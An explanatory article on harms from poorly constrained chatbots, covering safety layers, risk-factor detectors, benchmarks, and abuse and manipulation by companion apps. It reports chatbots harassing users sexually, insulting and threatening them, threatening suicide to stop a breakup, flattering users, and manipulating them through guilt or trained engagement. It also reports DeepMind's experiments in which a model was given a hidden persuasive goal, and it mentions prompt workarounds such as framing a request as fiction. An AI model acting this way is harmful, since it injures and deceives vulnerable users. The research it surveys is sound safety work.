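# Harms from poorly constrained conversational AI in everyday use

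## What limits a chatbot has, and what counts as harm

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on language models, software that developers train on huge amounts of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others are companion apps, such as Replika, which present the same kind of software as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than a hundred independent experts, estimated that general-purpose AI had almost a billion users in February 2026 (the number has since passed a billion) and that companion apps had tens of millions.

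People use chatbots for homework, but they also talk to them about loneliness, broken relationships and sometimes thoughts of suicide. Journalists have described users who became delusional over long conversations, and families have sued over deaths. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models answer such users, notes that the US Congress held five hearings on chatbots and mental health in 2025 alone and that 42 states have demanded safeguards from AI companies. The complaints involve threats and insults, manipulation, delusions that a chatbot reinforces, emotional dependence, suicide and violence. They all suggest that somebody failed to limit what the chatbot would write, or to whom.

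### How a chatbot is made, and what each layer restricts

A company building a chatbot first collects text from across the internet, removes duplicates and some of the harmful material, and trains a model on the rest for weeks or months. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which continues any text it receives in the manner that the text suggests. If it receives the opening of a cruel exchange, it will probably continue with more cruelty, because its training data includes cruel exchanges. The only limit at this stage is the choice of data, which controls the model's behavior only roughly.

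In the next stage, human-feedback training, people rate the model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kinds of reply they rated highly more likely. This can also teach the model to flatter, since people tend to rate agreeable replies highly. Companies use further training to teach refusals. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to steer people who mention hurting themselves towards help. All such training changes how likely a reply is, but doesn't guarantee or rule out any reply.

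Written rules set the target for training. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how they rank. Neither users nor businesses building on the model can switch off the hard rules, most of which are prohibitions. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else. The policy against abusive language is a default, so a user who asks for a roasting will generally get one. Further rules cover users under 18. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a revision or teach a model something nobody intended. Training also cannot cover every situation that comes up in real use, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to mistakes in new situations.

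The operator, the business that offers the chatbot to the public, then adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The operator may not be the company that made the model. A system prompt can limit the model to questions about parcel deliveries, or give it a name, a backstory and a flirtatious manner. It is easy to change, and outsiders seldom see it.

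Filters are separate from the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, web access and content processing. In ChatGPT, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) block replies that break the safety rules, with stronger protections for minors. OpenAI acknowledges that some content that should have been blocked got through, usually because the classifier rated it as less serious than it was.

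Age checks limit who can use a chatbot but don't change what it says. OpenAI long specified a single ideal behaviour for all users, and later began adding protections for users it knows are under 18. These protections depend heavily on OpenAI knowing that a user is a minor. Similarly, the parental controls it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* depend on a parent setting them up.

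Monitoring happens after a message has arrived, so it mainly limits how long a bad pattern can continue. When OpenAI's systems detect a user who is planning to hurt someone else, human reviewers look at the conversation. They can ban the account and may refer an imminent, serious threat to the police. OpenAI also shows break reminders in long sessions. When it announced them, it admitted that its GPT-4o model had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name a friend or relative whom the company may alert after automated detection and a check by trained reviewers (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

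Filters, age checks and monitoring are part of the product built around a model. When a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it without those protections. The safeguards inside the model are also easier to remove, and nobody can recall it.

### When a chatbot is poorly constrained

A chatbot is poorly constrained when one of these layers has a gap, foreseeable use runs into that gap, and no other layer covers it. Whether a chatbot has enough safeguards depends on how it will be used, not on how many it has. A general assistant with hundreds of millions of users needs a plan for suicidal teenagers, which a tool for summarising contracts can do without.

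Deliberate misuse, such as splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces to get around the limits, is a separate problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malicious use separately from malfunctions. The distinction is less clear when the workaround takes no skill. If a distressed person gets a dangerous answer by adding that it is for a story, the maker could have foreseen this, and the fault lies at least partly in the limit.

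Plain factual error should also be distinguished from harm caused by weak limits. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty, the problem is accuracy, and stricter rules would not have helped. A wrong drug dose from a product that its maker sells for health advice is both an error and a failure of limits. Some errors are unavoidable at present, but the product should have had a check on doses.

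Whether a model counts as poorly constrained depends partly on how it is deployed. A model that never had safety training may write appalling things on a researcher's own machine, but it would be odd to call it poorly constrained when the only person reading them expects them. The same model would be poorly constrained if it were offered as a public chatbot. Models with published weights fall in between. Their developer can no longer see who uses them, but can foresee that some people will remove the safeguards and that others will build companion apps.

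A companion app's system prompt might instruct the model to keep users talking. The model may be very well trained and is working as instructed, so the gap is in the limits set by the operator. Lonely people are obvious customers for such an app, and it is easy to foresee that some of them will find it hard to leave. OpenAI commits in its rules not to optimise replies for revenue, or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user, but an operator writing its own prompt may have made no such commitment.

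An assistant that starts out careful but becomes less so over a long conversation is harder to classify. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards are less reliable in long exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later. Moore and colleagues later measured such a decline. They had current models continue 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm, and used another model to score the replies. When they included 350 more of the earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

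Each additional 100 messages in a conversation raised delusion-linked behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate at which the chatbot discouraged harm by about 4 points. Conversation length had no detectable effect on active help with harm or on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

A developer that tested only short conversations would have approved this assistant, and for a while could have done so in good faith. After August 2025, no large developer could claim that the problem of long conversations was unforeseeable. OpenAI has since introduced safety summaries, which are short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports gains on the company's internal tests.

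### From a reply to an injury

A gap in a chatbot's limits causes harm only when the chatbot's behaviour changes what a person believes, feels or does, and that change leads to injury. Injury here includes death, physical wounds, psychiatric illness, and serious losses such as a ruined marriage or emptied savings.

A harmful reply that a model could produce may never reach a user. A filter may block it, or ordinary users may never lead the model to produce it. Moore and colleagues raise the second possibility about their own test, since replaying someone else's troubled conversation can lead a model to give replies that it might not give in typical use.

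Exposure may also have no effect, and many adults will dismiss a gushing compliment from a chatbot. But knowing that the other party is a machine may protect people less than one would expect. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people ordinarily take language as an expression of somebody's beliefs and feelings. Readers therefore perceive a mind behind fluent text, much as they see faces in clouds, and may keep doing so even when they know that software wrote it. The review offers this "linguistic pareidolia" as a concept, not a measurement, but it is a plausible reason why a reply could influence somebody who knows it came from a machine.

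A chatbot may affect someone without injuring them, because a sister notices, a doctor steps in, or the enthusiasm wears off. An injury that follows heavy chatbot use might also have happened anyway, since people became psychotic and killed themselves long before chatbots existed. Manipulation complicates the distinction between effect and injury, because it may wrong a person even when no injury follows.

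The probability of injury is the product of the probabilities of each step leading to it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot shows a troubling behaviour in 2% of conversations, that the behaviour changes one in twenty of the people who encounter it, and that one in fifty of those changed is injured. Injury would then occur in about 2 of every 100,000 conversations. Halving the first figure would halve the injuries if the other two stayed the same, but studies of chatbot behaviour alone cannot establish whether they would.

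### Measuring behaviour in place of harm

A company that runs a chatbot sees every reply but almost nothing of what happens to the reader afterwards. In the Microsoft study *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore propose detecting risk factors, which are observable behaviours with a plausible path to harm. They chose eight, each narrow enough to judge from a single reply.

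- Claiming consciousness: the reply attributes awareness, subjective experience or a wish to go on existing to the model itself.
- Claiming human experience: the model appears as someone with a childhood, a family, hobbies or remembered events.
- Claiming physical embodiment: a body, a location, bodily sensations.
- Claiming emotions, beyond conventional phrases such as being happy to help.
- Attachment reinforcement: the reply asks the user to stay or come back because the model needs or misses them.
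- Human-replacement encouragement: the reply presents the model as better than friends, family or professional help, or as a substitute for them.
- Unconditional-agreement promise: a commitment to back the user whatever the evidence or the consequences.
- Privacy-violation encouragement: help with tracking, recording or exposing another person without permission.

Labelled examples are scarce, so the team generated its own. It used test prompts and simulated conversations to try to provoke each of the eight behaviours in several commercial models, and an automated judge then checked every reply for all eight. This produced 47,062 synthetic responses with 373,873 labels, of which only 2.7% were positive. One human annotator supplied 2,959 labels for comparison, and the automated labels matched 92.4% of them.

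The best detector works in two stages. A classifier that needs little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a language model judges only those. On human-labelled replies outside the training data, averaged over the eight behaviours, its precision was 86%, so about one flag in seven was a false alarm. Its recall was 76%, so it missed about a quarter of the real instances. Precision was 96.6% on a small public set of replies from users with delusions and an estimated 76.3%, with a wide margin of error, on conversations from Replika. The Replika excerpts contain much role-play narration, which the training data had left out, and it is unclear whether a narrated hug counts as a claim to have a body.

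A flag may be wrong, and even a correct one shows only that a behaviour occurred. The same affectionate sentence can have little effect on one reader and matter a great deal to another, and the detector has no information about either. Repeated behaviour is more significant than a single instance. In 6,237 replies from the DelusionEval conversations, after a reply that reinforced attachment, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely to do the same as the overall rate would predict. For claims of emotion, the factor was 3.6.

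The detector flagged 14.9% of those replies, against 1.5% of a sample from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Part of the difference arises because Moore and colleagues chose conversation excerpts that contained troubling behaviour. Akpinar and colleagues say that finding out which patterns, if any, predict injury would still take separate studies of users over time.

A second project, *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tests models against a stated code of conduct. It was first released in May 2026, and newer models were added in September. Under the code, chatbots should be plain about not being human, protect people's relationships with each other, and not prolong conversations beyond what helps the user. More than 30 psychologists contributed to the code, as did safety staff at AI companies and attorneys involved in lawsuits over chatbots. The test uses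 969 opening messages, of which 322 are real messages from WildChat and 647 are rewritten from real ones. Each of its 3,147 checks pairs a message with a requirement that some earlier model broke when answering it.

Of 26 models, xAI's Grok-3 did worst, breaking the requirement in 67.3% of checks. Its successor Grok-4.7, which came nineteen months later, did best at 13.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra broke it in 19.2% of checks and Anthropic's Claude-Opus-5.5 in 28.6%. The two most common failures across all models, at 63% each, were a model not disclosing that it is an AI when a user treats it as a person, and a model offering itself in place of human company. These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the test used only messages that had already made some model fail. The rates also depend on which model scores the replies. When Huang and colleagues had a stricter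 model score the same replies, the rates rose by 2.1 to 12.8 points but the ranking hardly changed, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

Huang and colleagues' test measures behaviours that they regard as precursors of harm. They do not claim that a single violating reply harms anyone, and measuring the harm itself would mean observing users over time. The test does not cover notifications, time limits or attachments that build over months. Its conversations are all in English and run to five turns at most. The code also reflects a choice of values, as its makers accept. Each requirement is a default that an informed adult may override, for instance by asking for role-play.

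### What each kind of evidence can show

Both projects study only the first link. Other methods cover later links, but usually give researchers less control over what they observe. The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how well each can show that chatbots injure people. The order would be nearly reversed if the question were which model behaves better.

| Kind of evidence | What it shows best | What it leaves open |
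|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | Whether a chatbot's behaviour changes people | Rare, severe or slow injuries |
| Clinical records | That an illness or injury occurred, and when | Whether it would have come anyway |
| Chat logs | What real users met, and how they answered | Life outside the chat; how typical the logs are |
| Court filings | A detailed account of one case | Whether the account is true and complete |
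| Simulated users | Behaviour over many turns | Any effect on a person |
| Scripted tests | Behaviour of many models under equal conditions | Everything after the behaviour |

Controlled trials come first because random assignment separates the chatbot's effects from existing differences between people who seek it out and people who don't. But they can't test for the worst injuries, because no ethics board would let researchers assign people to a chatbot they expect to cause a suicide. Trials therefore mostly measure moods, beliefs and habits over days or weeks.

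Clinicians who see a user's illness seldom see the whole conversation, and researchers who have the chat logs seldom see the illness. The logs behind DelusionEval contain 391,562 messages between users and chatbots, but all of the users reported harm. Without logs from similar users who were not harmed, nobody can tell which chatbot behaviors contributed to the harm.

Simulated users, either researchers or programs posing as customers, allow comparisons that real conversations do not. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared matched conversations in which the user's distress escalated, with and without a delusion. With distress alone, every model's rate of unsafe behaviour stayed below 6%. When the user also voiced a delusion, the models split into a safer and a less safe group, a difference that a test of distress alone would have missed.

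Simulations rely on guesses about what real users do. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) adds that such tests usually check whether a chatbot avoids a harmful reply, not whether it recovers after giving one. It recommends replaying real conversations or building simulated users from them.

Replaying logged conversations through a bare model may understate the problems that users of the finished product encounter. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on their logs, most of which came from that same model, delusion-linked behaviour appeared in 50.3% of the scored replies, compared with 86.2% in the originals. Some of the drop was inevitable because the team had selected the worst stretches. But the rerun also lacked any system prompt, memory or other context that the original product had supplied.

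Court filings are the hardest evidence to weigh. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which a family filed in August 2025, describes a teenager who used ChatGPT for homework help, then confided in it, and later died by suicide. No laboratory study follows one person through that whole sequence. But the complaint is one side's account, written to win the case, and as Huang and colleagues note of the lawsuits they cite, complaints contain allegations rather than court findings.

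## Abuse: insults, threats and unwanted sexual messages

Most harms attributed to chatbots depend on what the user later believes or does. Abuse is more direct, because a message can frighten or humiliate the person who reads it. A chatbot abuses someone when it sends them degrading, threatening or unwanted sexual messages. People also use chatbots to abuse each other, as when users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real women, but in that case the abuser is the user, not the chatbot.

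Whether a message is abusive depends on its context and target as well as its wording. Someone who asks to be roasted has asked for the insults, and the threat in a blackmail letter written for a novel is aimed at a character. Blunt criticism, such as saying that a business plan will lose money, may hurt, but it is about something a person has made or done. Calling the plan's author worthless is an attack on the person.

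Abuse is harder to judge in role-play, which is very common. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0% of the chat sessions that users donated for research, and role-play with illicit or taboo scenarios in 30.7%. Counting every threat or sexual message as abuse would include much of what these users wanted. Consent separates abuse from wanted role-play. In *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) borrow a standard from feminist scholarship, under which consent must be voluntary, informed, specific, unburdensome and open to withdrawal. Someone who agrees to a romance has not agreed to a rape scene, and the agreement ends when they type "stop". One user in their study had paid $5 for Replika's "Romantic Partner" setting, and then complained that the chatbot assaulted them in role-play.

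### Whether abuse needs an intention

The word "abuse" usually implies an intent to hurt or dominate, and it is doubtful that a chatbot intends anything. Freire and colleagues distinguish describing a system as if it had goals, which can be useful, from claiming that it really has intentions, which needs its own evidence. Readers tend to sense a mind behind any fluent text, so a user's impression that a chatbot is being cruel is weak evidence of cruelty.

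Namvarpour and colleagues define AI-induced sexual harassment as unwanted sexual behaviour by an AI system that creates a hostile environment, violates a user's boundaries or causes distress. In their view, the distress is no smaller because the source isn't human. Their definition depends on the effect on the user, so it can be applied without settling whether chatbots have intentions. Product safety works in a similar way, since a heater that burns people is dangerous even though it has no intentions.

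It seems better to define abuse as a message that degrades, threatens or sexualises someone without their agreement, and to use its effect on them to judge how serious it was. If effect alone decided what counts as abuse, a sensitive writer could call any honest review abusive, and a threat would stop being one if the recipient laughed. Intention still matters when judging the people behind the product, because a company that knowingly uses sexual messages to sell subscriptions has done something worse than one whose filter failed.

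### Tay and Sydney

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. It imitated the writing style of a 19-year-old American and learned from the people who wrote to it. Some of them deliberately taught it racist and sexist phrases, often through a function that made it repeat whatever they typed. Tay also produced hateful replies that nobody had dictated, such as telling a user who asked whether the Holocaust had happened that it was made up. Microsoft suspended the account after 16 hours and more than 96,000 posts. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users, as the BBC reported in *Tay*.

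Tay had some limits, including canned answers on a few sensitive subjects, but it lacked a reliable check on what it picked up from strangers and then posted in public. The users who provoked the insulting posts had asked for them, but that didn't make the posts acceptable to the people and groups they insulted.

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using technology from OpenAI. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its code name during development. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, talked to it for two hours and described the conversation in The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. The chatbot declared, "out of nowhere", that it loved him, then tried to persuade him that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. Roose replied that he was happily married and tried to change the subject. He recalls,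 in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Love at First Click?* (2023), that the chatbot kept returning to the topic for much of the next hour. The chatbot was hostile to other testers. According to Fortune (2023), it insisted that the year was 2022 and told people who corrected it to "change their attitude".

Microsoft's Bing chatbot at first had no limit on the length of a conversation. After a week of public testing, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or depart from its intended tone. Microsoft explained that a very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes copies the tone of the person writing to it. The company also admitted that it hadn't fully foreseen people using a search tool for entertainment. It then capped conversations at six turns. *The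 new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's later account of its safety measures, calls the problem "conversational drift". More than two years later, OpenAI acknowledged that its own safeguards weaken in long exchanges.

Microsoft added that most users would never see such replies, because producing them took a lot of prompting. That might explain the dark fantasies that the chatbot described to Roose, but it hardly explains the declarations of love, which continued while he was trying to stop them. A year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose wrote that the most common complaint he heard about chatbots was that they were too boring.

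### What Replika users shared

Replika, the most studied companion app, for years sold erotic role-play as a paid feature. Its users have a large Reddit forum where they post screenshots of their conversations. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected six years of these posts, up to March 2023, and used text-recognition software to read the images, which gave them 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users.

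Two researchers coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts by hand and drew up a list of 13 harmful behaviours in six categories. GPT-4o then applied the list to the rest. A behaviour counted as harmful if users reported distress or if it could plausibly lead to harm. 10,371 excerpts and their accompanying posts (29.3%) qualified. The percentages below are shares of the 10,314 instances sorted into categories.

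| Category | Share of harmful instances | Behaviours within it |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct 16.3%, antisocial behaviour 10%, physical aggression 8% |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard 13.2%, control 6.2%, manipulation 3.5%, infidelity 3% |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 18.7% | One behaviour |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Verbal abuse 6.4%, biased opinion 3% |
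| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Substance abuse 4.5%, self-harm and suicide 2.9% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | One behaviour |

The largest category covers much more than abuse of the user, including simulated bank robberies and cruelty to animals. Users invited some of this behavior through a popular forum challenge, which was to hand Replika a virtual gun or knife and see what happened. Sexual misconduct and verbal abuse fit this section's subject more closely, and together they make up a little under 23% of the harmful instances. Sexual misconduct mostly means advances that the user had refused or objected to, but it also covers any sexual conversation involving minors. In one case of verbal abuse, a user asked Replika what it had learned about them, and it replied, "You're a failure."

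Some of the violence arose within scenes that users had started. One user typed that they fell to the ground, and Replika then described shooting them in the head and abusing their corpse. The user had agreed to role-play but reacted with shock to this turn. The study's category of physical aggression does not separate such cases from violence that users willingly took part in as role-play.

Zhang and colleagues also identified four roles the chatbot can play, based on who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. The chatbot is a *perpetrator* when it starts the behaviour and carries it out, as with an unprompted insult. It is an *instigator* when it starts the behaviour but leaves the user to act, for instance by bringing up the pleasure of being cut with a knife. It is a *facilitator* when the user starts the behaviour and the chatbot joins in or offers help,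 as when Replika told a user who wanted to drink heavily that it would be a pleasure to help. It is an *enabler* when it only endorses what the user has started or lets it pass, as when Replika answered "I love him too" to a user who praised the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler.

A chatbot that abuses its user is nearly always classed as a perpetrator, the role to which Zhang and colleagues attach the most responsibility. They want developers held accountable when a chatbot takes this role. Although the role names suggest motives, the classification depends on who raised the subject and what the chatbot wrote next, which anyone with a full transcript can check.

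GPT-4o's labelling is fairly reliable but not exact. On the 2,000 hand-coded excerpts, its agreement with the researchers was 0.66, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers found harm in 454 of those excerpts, or 22.7%. The overall figure of 29.3% is too far above that to be explained by sampling chance, so GPT-4o probably labelled some excerpts as harmful that a person would not have.

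More seriously, none of these percentages is a rate of abuse among Replika users. People share conversations they find funny, touching or appalling, and nobody knows how many ordinary ones they left out. Suppose, with invented figures, that Replika produces abuse in 1,000 of a million conversations, and that users post one in ten of the abusive conversations but only one in a thousand of the others. The forum would then hold 100 abusive conversations and 999 ordinary ones, so abuse would make up about 9% of the posts when the true rate was 0.1%. The posts could also understate abuse if people kept the most humiliating exchanges to themselves. The study shows that these behaviours occurred and what forms they took.

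### Unwanted advances and their effects

Namvarpour and colleagues searched reviews of Replika in Google's app store for complaints of sexual harassment. They started with 154,315 reviews from September 2017 to October 2023 and narrowed them to 35,105 negative ones of moderate length. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as possible complaints, and the team kept 800 after checking them by hand. The team did not check the reviews that GPT-3.5 left unflagged, and it had excluded the longest reviews to save money, so it may have missed some of the most detailed accounts.

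In 177 of the 800 reviews, users described advances that continued after they had objected. Another 106 concerned photos, either sexual images that the chatbot sent unasked or requests for pictures of the user. In 85, users had tried the app's own safety measures, by voting replies down, typing "stop" or choosing a setting such as "friend", but the advances continued. One had picked "brother" to prevent them.

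Some reviewers described disgust and discomfort, and a few described more severe distress. One reported panic attacks and sleepless nights after the chatbot wrote that it would chase them. Another, who had installed the app to talk through their anxiety, wrote that it had left them traumatised and crying. Several believed the chatbot was watching them through their camera, because it had claimed to be. In 24 reviews, sexual messages had got in the way of the support users were looking for. These accounts are good evidence that a chatbot's messages can hurt people, but they are short and anonymous, with no medical record or follow-up, so they can't show how long the distress lasted or how many people had it.

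The complaints were always a small share of reviews, peaking at 2.97% in December 2022, when Replika introduced erotic selfies for male avatars. They fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features early in 2023. This pattern suggests that product decisions caused much of the problem, although press coverage may also have changed what people chose to write about. Namvarpour and colleagues also point to training. Replika's maker had adjusted its model using user feedback, and earlier research described its main users as young men, who more often start offensive exchanges. If training favours what one group likes, the model may behave the same way with other users.

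Chatbots other than Replika also make unwanted advances. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of posts about companion chatbots, some users reported that role-play bots kept forcing closeness on their characters after they tried to stop it. One user sometimes had to rewrite the bot's messages. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found a small group of Character.AI users on Reddit who were surprised or annoyed at how readily chatbots turned conversations sexual, but complaints that the chatbots were not sexual enough were far more common. Blocking all sexual content would therefore take away something that many adults want. They would lose very little if chatbots reliably stopped when a user refused.

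### Why not close the window?

A human harasser may know where the victim lives or control their salary. A chatbot usually has no such power, so a new user who dislikes its messages can largely solve the problem by closing the window. One reviewer who had wanted a friend decided to uninstall the app after it offered nude pictures. But people can close the window only after the message has arrived, which would have been too late for the reviewer with the panic attacks.

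Leaving is harder for someone attached to the chatbot. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who began a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman chose a Character.AI character from a book she didn't know. It seemed like a gentleman at first, but later it told her she looked like an idiot and should change her dress before a party. When she wanted to break up, it wrote that it would kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her, and she is now afraid to try another such relationship.

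She did get away, so the objection holds in the narrowest sense, but the chatbot had made leaving frightening, as an abusive partner might. Closing the app was not enough for another woman, whose companion app sent notifications to her phone while she was visiting her human boyfriend, asking why she was with somebody else.

The reaction to Replika's restrictions in February 2023 gives some idea of how much an attached user could lose by deleting a chatbot app. After a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, the company removed erotic role-play, and *Me and My Bot* (2026) recounts how users posted about their grief on Reddit in large numbers. "It's hurting like hell," one wrote. These users were grieving the loss of only part of the chatbot's behaviour, whereas deleting the app would mean losing all of it.

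Some Replika users had paid for a sibling or mentor setting and still received advances, so leaving the app would have meant giving up the protection they had bought. Abuse can also bring in money. In 93 of the 800 reviews, users described romantic or sexual messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription. One user received blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message, supposedly because the chatbot had missed the user.

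One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had a chatbot boyfriend that blocked her when they argued. Winning it back used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay the app for more.

Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's urge to build and look after relationships. Their 16 interviewees were volunteers, a few of whom had already posted about their relationships, and are not typical users. The interviews also can't establish that anyone planned the arguments, since a model trained on romantic fiction may well produce jealous quarrels without being designed to. But the company earns the money either way, and it can see from its own records when people pay. It also can't treat a user's freedom to leave as a safeguard when its product makes leaving hard.

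## Manipulation: influence that bypasses a person's judgement

People can usually tell when a chatbot has insulted them, but they are less likely to notice when it has manipulated them, and may even think it gave good advice. The definition of manipulation also matters more than the definition of abuse, because a lot of harmless conversation changes people's minds too.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

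*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what someone believes or does. Manipulation is the harmful kind, which deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a mental shortcut or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if these hold up to the listener's scrutiny.

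Suppose a bank's chatbot is instructed to sell a savings plan. If it explains the returns and fees and lets the customer compare them with those of other plans, that is rational persuasion. If it makes the customer feel like a bad parent for hesitating, that is manipulation. Showing the plan at the top of the list is nudging, which changes how the options are arranged but leaves them all available. Locking the customer's account until they sign up is coercion, because it takes options away. Inventing a 9% return is deception, which Akbulut and colleagues class as a special case of manipulation because it deliberately creates a false belief.

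Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the subversion of someone's reasoning, and according to DeepMind, every attempt at manipulation involves it, even one that fails. *Outcome harm* occurs when the attempt succeeds and the person believes or does something against their interests. A customer who buys the savings plan out of guilt and later finds that it suits them has suffered only process harm.

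European law focuses mainly on outcomes. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit vulnerabilities only if they "cause or are likely to cause... significant harm". A chatbot that used guilt to keep someone talking for another minute would probably be allowed under this rule, even if it did this to a million people. DeepMind's researchers also count smaller losses, partly because a small loss to each person may add up to a large one for society.

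### Can a model manipulate without an aim?

The word "deliberately" is awkward when the manipulator is software. Suppose a developer trains a companion model to favour the replies that keep people talking longest. Nobody tells the model to use guilt, and it has no wish for companionship, but replies like "You're leaving already?" keep some users in the chat, so training makes them more common. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) accepts that training incentives can produce manipulation without any malicious instruction, much as they can produce flattery.

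Because the company chose the training target, it could be called the manipulator if it knows what its model has learned. If nobody there ever looked, the company has been careless, but it is a stretch to say that it deliberately subverted anyone's reasoning, even though the user's experience is the same in both cases.

As with abuse, it seems better to leave intention out of the definition and consider it only when judging the company. The companion's model produces guilt-inducing replies because they worked on earlier users, and this selection can play the role that intention plays in human manipulation. This helps address the worry that a definition without intention covers too much, since a sad song also moves people without giving them reasons. DeepMind also measures manipulation without relying on intention, by counting manipulative cues in the text of a reply.

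### DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards, and the rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. The cards and the model both favoured one side.

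In both versions of the chats, the system prompt gave the model a hidden goal. For explicit steering, the prompt also included instructions to use specific manipulative cues. For non-explicit steering, it included no instruction to manipulate, and it prohibited deceiving the participant or inventing information.

Afterwards, participants gave their position again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to ask for professional advice and whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, and could ask to consult an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. Participants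 learned at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were invented.

The table gives odds ratios for the chat against the information cards, with explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second. A ratio of 1 means the outcome was as likely with the chat as with the cards, and a ratio of 2 means the chat doubled the odds.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
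| Existing belief became stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed the petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model had by far its largest effect in finance. Among people whose first choice of fund went against the model's goal, 65% switched after explicit steering and 62% after non-explicit steering, compared with 35% of those who read cards. The chats also made people more willing to stake their bonus. In public policy, the chats changed beliefs and led to more signatures, but the small increase in donations could have been chance. In health, explicit steering made people somewhat more likely to switch supplements, while non-explicit steering was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference. No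 effect on health behaviour was distinguishable from zero.

These ratios measure the effect of a one-sided chat, which is not the same as the effect of manipulation, because a chat, unlike a card, can answer questions and respond to doubts. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The cards also varied in strength. Those in the health experiments were written as reviews from other users and were unusually convincing, so they were harder for the model to beat.

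Comparing the two kinds of steering comes closer to isolating the effect of manipulation, and it shows no clear effect on beliefs. In the policy chats, a second model checked replies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, hostility towards an out-group, doubt about other sources of information, doubt about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. About 49% of people switched sides under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, a difference that could easily be chance.

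Explicit steering did have a clear advantage in strengthening beliefs in finance, and in both strengthening and switching them in health. Part of the health result may be because participants there found the non-explicitly steered model more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

Conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, whereas those that contained hostility towards an out-group or doubt about other sources were more likely to. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting. The counts are also uncertain, because the judging model agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set.

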